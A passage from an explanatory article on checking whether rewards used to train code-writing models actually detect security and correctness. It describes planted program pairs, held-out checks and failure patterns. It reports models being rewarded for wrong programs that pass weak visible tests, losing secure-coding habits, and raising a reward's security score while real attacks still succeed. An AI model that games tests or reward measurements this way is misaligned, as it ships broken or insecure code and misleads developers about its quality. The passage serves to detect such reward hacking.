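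$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{r(y_i^+)>r(y_i^-)\}$$

If the reward gives both programs the same score in all 30 varied pairs, the true coverage is probably below about 10%. If it scores the better program higher in 35 of 50 pairs, the 95% interval for coverage is 56% to 81%. The developer should also count the pairs in which the worse program scores higher, since those would train the model to write worse programs.

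The pairs need some care:

- Both programs should pass the same functional tests, and an attack, a measurement or an expert should confirm that they differ in the intended property.
- They should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the secure program is also longer and better commented, a judge may prefer it for those reasons.
- The set should include control pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as variable names of equal clarity. Kadam cites a study in which renaming variables or adding comments changed the scores of every model judge tested.
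- Some pairs should contain a correct program and a wrong one that passes the visible tests. These check the tests themselves.

Planted pairs show whether a reward can detect a difference, but the model may never write both versions. The developer should also sample programs from the starting model and run the held-out checks on those that receive equal rewards. Zhang did this for functional errors, drawing 16 samples per task before training. Training later rewarded wrong programs more on tasks where the weak tests had accepted some wrong samples than on tasks where they had accepted none, a difference of 43.8 percentage points.

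During training, the developer runs the held-out checks at regular intervals on a fixed set of tasks, starting with the untrained model. The results should include the functional pass rate, the joint pass rate and the share of passing programs that have the property, all broken down by task. Reliably detecting a fall in that share from 40% to 30% takes about 360 passing programs at each checkpoint, and more if many of them come from the same few tasks. Repeating the run with other random seeds shows whether a change recurs or was due to chance in one run.

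Different faults leave different patterns in these results:

- If more programs pass and the secure share stays the same on each task, training is producing more insecure working code without changing the model's habits. Adding a security term would address this.
- If the secure share falls on tasks that the model could already solve, as it did on SafeSQL, training is changing the habit itself. The developer should stop and add the missing term before continuing.
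- If the reward's own security score rises while executed attacks succeed as often as before, the measurement is at fault. FALCON's comparison of rewards showed why the training score alone can't reveal this.
- If visible tests improve and hidden functional tests don't, the functional tests need work. The hidden tests can combine features that the visible ones check separately, as in the SpecBench experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

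Once a developer adds a held-out check to the reward, they need a new held-out check to replace it. The planted pairs also need updating, preferably with programs from the latest version of the model, because the model may have learned ways of writing insecure or wasteful code during training that the original pairs don't contain.
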